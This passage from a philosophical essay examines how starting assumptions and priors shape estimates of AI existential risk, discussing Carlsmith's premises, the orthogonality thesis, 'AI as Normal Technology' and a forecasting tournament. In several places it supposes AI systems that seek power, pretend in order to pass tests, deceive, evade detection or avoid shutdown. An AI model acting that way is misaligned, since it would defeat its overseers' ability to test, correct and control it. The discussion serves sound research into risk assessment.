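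But the numbers depend on the rival hypothesis, and coin-tossing is an easy one to rule out. If the rival is that the sun will rise until 1 January 2050 and then stop, both hypotheses predict the same sunrises before that date, so the likelihood ratio is 1 each day and the odds don't change. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised this objection, and he replied that a person who bets heavily on one such date will still make few mistakes, because she expects the usual thing on every other day. That is true, but another reader pointed out that a single mistake can do great harm. Someone might be 99% sure that God will send everyone to hell on that date unless she joins a monastery. She would waste her life there, and no evidence could correct her in time. Yudkowsky agreed that for practical purposes a prior also has to avoid particularly harmful mistakes. So besides giving induction some small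 chance, we have to give little weight to patterns that change at arbitrary dates. Indifference and the Solomonoff prior failed to justify that kind of bias.

Yudkowsky's other item relies on the idea of well-ordering. An ordered set is *well-ordered* if every countdown through it must end. One example is the list of all the even numbers followed by all the odd ones: 0, 2, 4, ..., 1, 3, 5, .... A countdown from 5 can go to 3 and then 1, but after that it has to jump to some even number. However large that number is, only finitely many even numbers come before it, so the countdown ends. The positive fractions are not well-ordered, because a countdown can go from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on forever. Ordinals measure the lengths of well-ordered lists, some of which are far longer than the list of evens followed by odds.

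These countdowns matter because no consistent system of ordinary mathematics can prove its own consistency. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent by assuming that countdowns through a certain very long ordering always end. Stronger systems generally need longer orderings, and if a long ordering is well-ordered, so are the shorter ones it contains. Yudkowsky proposes that we could trust all the mathematics we use by making one such assumption about a long enough ordering. When several readers objected that ordinals are well-ordered by definition, he explained that he meant assuming that a particular ordering, one a computer could work with, is well-ordered.

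He hoped that we might eventually replace this assumption with evidence, since a system of mathematics becomes more credible each time it passes a test that an inconsistent system would probably have failed. But he pointed out that some inconsistent systems have no contradiction short enough for anyone to find, so a long search that finds nothing may not be strong evidence of consistency.

Some readers doubted that two assumptions were enough. To get from 120 successful predictions to confidence in a law, a person has to remember the predictions, reason correctly, and accept probability theory as the right guide to how confident to be. Yudkowsky replied to the last point that anyone who believes in a prior already believes in probability. Another reader suggested counting logic and Bayes' rule as rules of inference rather than beliefs. Lewis Carroll's story of the Tortoise gives some support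 to that, since no list of beliefs can replace the willingness to use a rule. But we still rely on the rules, and Yudkowsky's total is two only if we don't count them. The suggestion also doesn't cover memory, which isn't a rule of inference.

Others objected to the word "faith". One said he saw no reason to have faith in something he was uncertain about. Another said he didn't have faith in induction but simply did it, and only sometimes, since the more toothpaste he has squeezed from a tube, the more he expects it to be empty. Yudkowsky denied that he was doing the same thing as a believer who starts with a probability of 1 that Christ died for our sins. The difference is real, because that believer could never learn that he was wrong, while a person who gives induction one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ doesn't yet believe in it and has only declined to rule it out.

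## Which premises in arguments about AI risk rest on starting assumptions

Anyone who accepts induction and Bayes' rule still needs a prior before she can use evidence to estimate how dangerous AI is. People arguing about AI risk seldom state that prior as a single number. They spread it over several premises, and evidence bears on some much more than on others. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, numbered his premises and put a probability on each, which makes his assumptions easy to find.

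### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, using models of the world that represent fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. He expects such systems to have a reason to seek power because it helps with almost any objective. He contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread.

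The premises concern what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | How far evidence bears on it now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Directly: researchers can measure what AI systems do |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Directly: we can see what companies build and sell |
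| 3. It is much harder to build one that would not seek power in unintended ways than one that would but still looks attractive to use | 40% | Partly; the number is mostly judgement |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Little; mostly judgement about how people will react |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Little; mostly judgement |
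| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Little; partly a question of ethics |

The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that human civilisation could realistically have.

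His main doubt about the second premise was that collections of specialised tools might do the work without any system that plans. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, so that doubt is weaker than it was in 2021. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to a list of related claims, including that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test a claim like that on existing systems.

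Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise is his judgement of reasons on both sides, with no measurement behind it. Developers choose among systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives, so good behaviour in training may not last. But he thinks that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and he expects ordinary tests to expose many failures before release. A system could pass the tests by pretending, but only if it cared about being released, stood to gain from it and escaped detection.

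The next two premises depend largely on how people respond. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith expects smaller failures to alarm people before anything that bad happens. He also expects the least careful developers to keep going, and others to follow to avoid falling behind. There are some precedents for restraint, since several countries cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents and people have refrained from cloning humans. But there is no record of how governments respond to AI systems that seek power on a large scale.

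If evidence made the first two premises certain, the total would rise only from 5% to 10%, because their uncertainty had cut it by about half. The third premise can change the total much more. With the first two certain and the last three unchanged, the total is about 1% if the third has a probability of 5%, and about 23% if that probability is 95%.

Two people who agree completely about what AI systems can do today could have estimates even further apart than this. Someone who thinks safe systems are very hard to build will probably also expect more failures, and worse ones. If she gives 90% to each of premises 3, 4 and 5 and otherwise uses Carlsmith's figures, her total is 36%. Someone who gives the same three premises 10%, 30% and 10% gets 0.15%.

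The number of premises also affects the total. Someone who won't go above 90% on any premise will get at most 53% from six premises and 35% from ten, however good the case is. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he admits he was used to the longer one by then. His total is also a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the total varied from about 1% to about 40%.

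Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their claim applies only if somebody uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They don't need Carlsmith's first two premises, but they need the other four to be almost certain. For those four to have a combined probability of 95%, they would have to average nearly 99%.

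Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, had already criticised this sort of confidence in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say this confidence depends on assuming that people would give a system great power before seeing how it behaved in less important work, and that a deceptive system could defeat every attempt to detect it. Neither assumption is absurd, but making either one 99% probable would take a great deal of evidence. A person could also become that confident by starting with a prior that almost any AI will have the wrong aims.

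### Mistrust of nature

In his 2024 essay *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith traces such a prior to a general outlook that he finds in Yudkowsky's writing and calls *deep atheism*. Besides not believing in God, a deep atheist refuses to trust nature, or intelligence as such, without evidence that it deserves trust. Carlsmith derives this outlook from three ideas, which form a four-step argument.

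1. No good mind made the world. If a perfect God had made it, we could expect whatever exists to be good in some way, even if we couldn't see how. Without God, the fact that something exists is no reason to think it good.
2. We should try to see things as they are, not as we would like them to be. So we may not raise the probability of a pleasant hypothesis because the alternative would be horrible.
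3. A hypothesis on which things are some particular way starts out improbable. If any of a million people could have committed a murder, we need a lot of evidence before we concentrate on one of them.
4. To be good is to be a particular way. So before we look, any given thing is probably not good.

"Not good" here means indifferent. Shaking a box of sand probably won't produce a sandcastle, because a sandcastle is one particular arrangement among many. Being evil is a particular way to be, just as being good is, so the argument gives no reason to expect evil either.

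Carlsmith says that this is far from rigorous. It depends on a person's ethics, because someone who cares only about preventing suffering should be content with a random heap of sand. Evidence can also overturn it quickly. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but someone looking at their car can still be confident that it is one. A deep atheist could in principle look around and become 99% sure that all will be well, but when Yudkowsky looked, he saw disease, death and incompetent institutions.

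The third step, like the principle of indifference, depends on how we list the possibilities. "This man is not the murderer" is also a hypothesis, and it is true of nearly everyone. Carlsmith suggests that it is less particular than "This man is the murderer", but he concedes that "particular" may only mean "improbable to begin with", which would make the third step uninformative.

A prior about random outcomes also applies only if something like chance produces the outcome. A child with a bucket makes sandcastles quite often, though chance rarely would. Similarly, Carlsmith argues that people value things they can find nearby, such as friendship and pleasure, because evolution shaped them in surroundings that contained those things. Developers shape an AI's objectives through training rather than choosing them at random, and his third premise in the earlier argument concerns how well training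 works. Someone who thinks most possible objectives are bad still has to show that training usually fails to pick out the good ones.

The evidence only partly supports one of Yudkowsky's own examples. Some biologists once hoped that predators would evolve to limit their breeding and so conserve their prey. Yudkowsky replied that when Michael Wade bred beetles by selecting groups with small populations, the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, especially female ones. Carlsmith checked the paper and found that these beetles ate fewer eggs and larvae on average than the comparison group, and he found nothing about females. But Wade reported that the groups reached small populations in different ways. Some did eat more of their young, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs.

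Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, doubts that arguments often lead people to adopt such an outlook. After C. S. Lewis's wife died of cancer, he wondered whether God might be evil, though he had learned nothing new about how common cancer is. Nielsen thinks temperament, culture and experience form these attitudes, and that intellectual beliefs often matter least. This claim is about what causes people to hold an outlook, and a person may have better grounds for hers than whatever first led her to it, like the student who took up presentism because it felt familiar.

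Nielsen, who is also an atheist, prefers what he calls *optimistic cosmism*. He thinks the universe doesn't care about us, but that small physical systems like human beings can understand their surroundings and make them safer, for example with medicine and courts. He finds this surprising, since we can easily imagine universes that nobody inside them could understand. He admits that our survival so far is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could be wondering about it in a universe too hostile for people. He also says that "friendly" and "hostile" may be narrowly human notions, and that it would take a lot of work to turn the dispute into a scientific question.

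Explicit reasoning may not even be able to assess a prior this general. A person's sense of how things tend to go draws on more experience than she can put into words, and she can't pass it on to anyone else. She might keep the prior even if someone refuted every argument she gave for it. This is plausible about the outlook as a whole, but less plausible about narrower claims that people derive from it, such as that intelligence doesn't bring good aims with it.

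### Whether intelligence brings good aims

Yudkowsky expects intelligence to help a system achieve its goals, but not to determine what those goals should be. He appeals to Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. According to Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, a version of this view, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want. Carlsmith gives the example of a program built to *lose* at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty instead.

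The example supports the thesis well as Bostrom states it, since the thesis is only about what is possible. High intelligence and good aims could still tend to occur together in practice, for instance because intelligent agents might learn that cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith credits the point about this tendency to the philosopher David Chalmers. He replies that many intelligent people have committed atrocities, and that an AI much stronger than humans might have little to gain by cooperating with them. His reply makes it unwise to rely on such a tendency, but doesn't show that there is none.

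Moral realists of the kind Carlsmith discusses believe in moral facts that are not part of nature and don't depend on what anyone wants. He points out that only one version of this view is reassuring about AI.

- If the moral facts have no influence on what anyone thinks, an AI has no way to discover them. Neither do we, so our moral intuitions are no better evidence than those of a machine that wants only paperclips.
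- If reasoning reveals the facts but doesn't make anyone care about them, an AI may know perfectly well what is right and do something else.
- If reasoning reveals the facts and also changes what the reasoner wants, a sufficiently intelligent AI will become good without further training.

Carlsmith suggests that people who believe the last of these are making the theist's mistake of trusting that goodness will somehow get into the world. But a realist might have arguments for her view, and Carlsmith grants that it is an empirical question how often wishful thinking explains hopeful beliefs.

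If the last version is true, we should also expect AI systems to come to agree with us about how to act, as we expect them to agree with us about mathematics. We would have real reason to doubt that intelligence is separate from good aims if systems behaved better as they became more capable, even though their developers had not selected them for good conduct. It wouldn't be enough for a system to describe human morality accurately, which everyone in the dispute expects, or to behave well after its developers had trained it to.

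### Whether change will be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor start instead from the expectation that AI will affect society much as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products that use them, and people's adoption of those products. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, however fast the methods improve. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. It began to do more when factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines.

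Kapoor and Narayanan have evidence that AI is following the same course. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Adoption is slower where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests, which let it use the fact that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that the writer Derek Thompson agrees with them about jobs, though he disagrees about safety. American growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment is rising even in some occupations that seemed easy to automate.

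The adoption figures are now two years old, and critics dispute what follows from such evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast AI can improve. *AI is not normal technology* grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this puts AI in the same category as past technologies. That objection is logically correct. Effects that start gradually may or may not stay gradual, so a gradual start is only weak evidence of what comes later. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that calling AI "normal" doesn't mean it will be trivial to adapt to. They would have called their essay "AI as Technology" if they had thought readers would understand that they were rejecting the idea that AI is exceptional.

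Slow adoption is also better evidence about jobs than about catastrophes. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that an attacker who uses AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. An AI system that has escaped its developer's control presumably wouldn't have to wait either.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on the assumption that a system has to earn trust in stages when they discuss misaligned AI. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory. This is a good reply to the fear that an AI will take its instructions too literally, but a weaker one to the fear that a system will behave well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. Developers can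 examine a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and protect whatever a deceptive system might attack. So they and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how many dangerous systems would get past these safeguards, which better evidence could partly settle.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. The asteroid YR4 posed a risk of this kind. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Research won't settle a forecaster's 10% chance of nuclear war in the same way, because that figure mostly allows for events that nobody can foresee. Research might also show that the risk of misalignment is high, and until somebody does the research,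 the present probability is the one to act on. The AI Futures Project objects that being speculative in this sense is no reason to give a risk low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to make reducing the uncertainty a main aim.

To its credit, "AI as Normal Technology" makes predictions that could turn out false. It argues that people are already close to the best possible performance in most real tasks, especially when they have simple tools. It therefore predicts that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that clearly did either would count against the essay's view. A study in which AI persuaded people to give a little money to charity wouldn't count, because people often do that anyway. This restriction is reasonable, but it leaves room to argue about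 which cases count. The essay also says that it states a worldview, and that evidence is unlikely ever to resolve the differences between worldviews. But if its predictions are serious tests, evidence ought to resolve at least some of those differences.

### Arguing about what nobody has experienced

Sceptics about AI risk can also appeal to Hume. He held that we learn what causes what only from experience, not by reasoning about the things themselves. Nobody has any experience of superintelligence, so by this standard nobody can tell by reasoning alone what one would do. In his essay "Of Commerce", Hume advised people not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to happen that will upset their reasoning. An empiricist about AI safety will therefore give more weight to experiments on existing systems than to theories about future ones. She may also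 doubt that a superintelligence could invent devastating weapons just by thinking, since it too would have to learn from experiments.

This is good advice about method, but it doesn't make the risk small. If we need experience to know that a superintelligence would be dangerous, we also need it to know that one would be safe. A sceptic who takes her uncertainty seriously may even have to raise her estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will one day have good reason to put the risk at 5% or more. Her present probability should be the average of those she might come to hold, weighted by their likelihood, so it should be at least 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%.

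To learn about future systems from experiments on present ones, we also have to assume that the two are alike in the relevant ways, and Hume thought that no argument could justify that sort of assumption. People on both sides make it, but they expect different patterns to continue. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Others point to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas people have a good deal of control over how they build AI.

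A *reference class* is the set of past cases someone uses to estimate the probability of a new one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. An insurer estimating a driver's risk can use the records of drivers in the same city, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. It is harder to choose a reference class for Greece leaving the euro, which could have been counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

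Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, worked out what various reference classes imply about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The priors for AGI causing human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. If we then got evidence ten times as probable if extinction was coming as if it wasn't, someone who started at 1 in 10,000 would move to about 1 in 1,000, and someone who started at 1 in 6 would move to 2 in 3. Freitas Groff concludes that reference classes give a non-speculative reason for concern, though most don't make extinction more likely than not. That seems fair, but Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint also seems fair, because the answer depends so heavily on which class we choose.

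A forecaster who has no reference class might use a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids strike because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, and they have records of thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable theory of losing control of AI, so forecasters are left with judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor compare to guessing. They add that every method requires the forecaster and her critic to share some basic assumptions that neither can prove. Car insurance forecasts also depend on such assumptions, but with AI the critic doesn't share them, and there are few results to check them against.

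A good record at forecasting other things does little to show that someone can estimate very small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. She could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the two answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to show that she is the worse forecaster using the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, but nobody has a record that long either.

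### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor think we should ask for evidence from people who give high probabilities of AI catastrophe, just as we would from someone who announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. That is reasonable, but the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence doesn't establish which claims are extraordinary. If this means that a claim with a very low prior probability needs very strong evidence, it follows from Bayes' rule, and we can apply it only after choosing the prior. Lack of precedent doesn't settle that choice, because human extinction would be unprecedented, but so would building machines more capable than ourselves and keeping control of them permanently.

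Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They later add that a government needs a stronger justification for restrictions if nobody has yet shown that the harm is real. These principles are about when to use public power, so somebody could accept both and still think the probability of catastrophe is 20%.

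### What would count against each assumption

| Assumption | Present support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible outcomes are good, so we should expect indifference | Weak: it depends on one's ethics and on how one counts outcomes | Evidence that the process producing the outcome favours good ones |
| Intelligence doesn't bring good aims with it | Good as a claim about what is possible, weak as a claim about what is likely | Systems that behave better as they become more capable, without training for it |
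| Training will often leave a dangerous tendency to seek power that tests miss | Contestable evidence, including some deception by current models | Reliable ways to inspect a system's aims, and continued good behaviour when it could gain power undetected |
| People won't correct failures in time | Weak: the precedents point both ways | Quick and lasting corrections after smaller failures |
| AI will change society slowly | Contestable evidence from earlier technologies and early adoption | Rapid adoption in work where mistakes are costly |
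| A dangerous system will fail in minor work first | Contestable evidence from ordinary products | A system that passes its tests and does serious harm once it has more power |
| Long theoretical arguments about the future usually fail | Weak: striking examples, but no fair count of successes and failures | A good record for such arguments in a sample nobody picked to make the point |
| Those who predict catastrophe bear the burden of proof | None as a rule for setting priors; as a rule for governments it is a moral principle | Equally unprecedented assumptions in the case for safety |

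None of these assumptions is a hinge commitment, because a researcher can doubt anything in the table and go on studying AI. Wright's conditions for entitlement also do little to justify taking any of these assumptions on trust, since we can check most of them against results, as we could check the gambler's faith in his dice. But only a large failure could provide the most decisive evidence about whether people would correct one in time, and by then it might be too late to use that evidence.

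## How much of the disagreement about AI risk starting assumptions explain

Two people can know the same facts about AI, understand each other's arguments, and still give risk estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. Different starting assumptions are an obvious explanation. If that explanation is right, more argument may not help. Some philosophers think reasoning cannot settle disputes over starting assumptions.

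### Disputes that argument may not settle

The American philosopher Robert Fogelin pointed out in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985) that people normally argue against a background of shared beliefs. Two climbers who disagree about the height of a mountain, for example, agree about how to measure it. A *deep disagreement* persists because the parties have different starting assumptions, including about what counts as evidence. In a dispute about abortion, one of Fogelin's examples, two people may agree about all the biology and still disagree about whether a foetus has the moral standing of a person. Fogelin concluded that argument cannot rationally resolve such a dispute, and quoted Wittgenstein's remark that "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

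A dispute can be long and bitter even when the two sides share enough beliefs for an argument to succeed, because people also hold out from pride or self-interest.

Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people can build common ground while they argue, by setting the disputed point aside and working from what they agree on. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that if neither side has the better reasons, both should suspend judgement, which would be a rational resolution, though not the one either side wanted. Pritchard thinks people can change one another's hinge commitments indirectly, by changing the beliefs around them. This is much how people stopped being certain that nobody had been to the moon.

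Lugg's reply works best when the two sides can name an observation that would change both their views. Researchers have asked people who disagree about AI to look for one.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, who had proved accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts on various risks. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion.

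Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), noticed that the two groups gave similar answers wherever they had clear past data, for example on global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency. They disagreed about things that had never happened, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe. We would expect this if the groups handled evidence similarly but started from different priors, since a prior matters most where there is least evidence.

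Alexander also suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a few months spent discussing AI alongside dozens of other questions was too little. By the time he wrote this, the institute had run a smaller project, in April and May 2023, that gave selected participants more time to discuss only AI. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes it in full, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

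The organisers chose eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. They also chose eleven people they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

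The sceptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them questioned experts on AI risk in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers will be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They made quick forecasts on 33 questions and careful ones on four. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

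"Existential catastrophe" here meant only human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year for at least a million years. This excludes a future in which AI rules over billions of living people, which Carlsmith would count. So the sceptics' figures are not estimates of Carlsmith's conclusion.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end they gave 0.12% and 20%.

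Even this slight convergence owed little to the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and a fifth gave no reason. The sixth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which seems like the result of an argument. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and a tenth corrected a typing mistake.

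### The size of the gap

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much evidence would move a person from one median to the other. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 0.0012, and 20% means odds of 0.25. Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of about 208, so the median sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it would be if one isn't. Eight independent observations, each twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, would be slightly more than enough.

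The same calculation for the other questions gives very different results.

| Question about AI | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant | Likelihood ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 333 |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| Deaths of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

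The groups nearly agree on the question in the last row, where the outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. That row differs from the first two in both its time span and its range of outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from each difference.

Estimates also varied widely around the median within each group. At the end of the project, the sceptics' estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2%, and the concerned participants' from 2.4% to 55%. The most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant almost agreed, but moving from the lowest sceptical estimate to the highest would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20,000. Nobody has a forecasting record that could show which of those two sceptics is right, and perhaps neither would defend the exact figure. Still, the labels "sceptic" and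 "concerned" divide a continuous range of views in two, and the sceptics did not share a common prior.

### Why eight weeks changed so little

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the participants weren't good enough, didn't engage, or didn't understand one another. The researchers found moderate evidence against this. Everyone put in at least about 25 hours, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one gap. The sceptics' account of the concerned group's position left out that group's own first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The omission is significant because survival and catastrophe each look less likely when we think of them as needing a long series of events.

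Failing to convert an opponent is also common in such projects. Among the scholars covered in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, all of whom had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% said it was complicated.

The second explanation, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, accounted for little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations rather than theory, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Yet Rosenberg and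 colleagues calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

That figure understates how useful the question is, because a sceptic can change her mind considerably while her estimate moves by very few percentage points. If she went from 0.12% to 1.2%, she would think the risk ten times as great, but she would have narrowed the gap by only about one percentage point. It is also hard for any question to do much better, because if a sceptic thought some answer likely and expected it to raise her estimate a great deal, her estimate should already be higher.

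Otherwise the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's minds were about whether researchers would learn to give AI systems the right aims, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Answering one group's questions would often not change the other's views. Questions about AI's economic effects and its progress on many particular abilities, two favourite topics of public debate, would do little to sway either group.

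The third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term, had much more support. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human mental performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

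The last explanation is that the groups differed in their general view of the world. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to animals that met a more intelligent species. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

The last two explanations are compatible. Saying that the groups expect different things after 2030 mostly describes their disagreement in more detail. Nobody has observed a world with such AI in it, so those expectations most likely come from general assumptions about how events unfold. But the evidence for this is largely what participants wrote and said about their reasons. Nobody tested whether changing a participant's assumption about the pace of history would change her forecast.

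### Other reasons for holding out

Part of the gap comes from how the organisers chose people. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction differed from the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of only about 8. The collaboration began with a ratio of 333 because the organisers had looked for people whose views were far apart. Its sceptics had also taken part in four months of the tournament without being persuaded, so the pool probably no longer included anyone whom the usual arguments could easily persuade. A group of 22 people chosen this way can show that informed disagreement about AI persists, but not how common it is.

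The participants' friends and colleagues may also influence them. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think responding to peers in this way is more likely to be sensible than conformist, since people whose judgement we trust would probably change their minds only after learning something important. But the researchers couldn't separate the two possibilities.

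Another commenter suspected the concerned group of *motivated reasoning*, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one would like to reach. If people who work on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster has little to lose by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This is a fair reason to be cautious about the concerned group's judgement, but it doesn't fully fit the results. People protecting their own importance should be reluctant to lower their estimates, yet six of the eleven concerned participants lowered theirs. Having a motive also wouldn't show that their arguments were bad.

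Another suggestion is that the concerned group relied on long arguments because of the position it had to defend. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence or a technology that killed everyone, so a sceptic can simply point to the past. Her opponent has to explain why the future will be different, which takes several steps. If this is right, the groups' attitudes to long arguments result from their disagreement about AI and don't explain it. The commenter who suspected motivated reasoning replied that this doesn't excuse the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong however good the reason for making them. The institute says it would like to investigate by checking whether the same people trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, that would look like special pleading.

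### What guests on a podcast disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests said about AI risk in nearly eight years of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running American show with many guests from AI. The models broke the guests' arguments into conclusions and premises, filled in premises that the speaker had left unstated, and classified each premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. Two people checked a sample of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them.

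For existential risk, the models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, a total of 9,182 pairs. They classified 82% of the pairs as real conflicts and searched for the *root* disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of the premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
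| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

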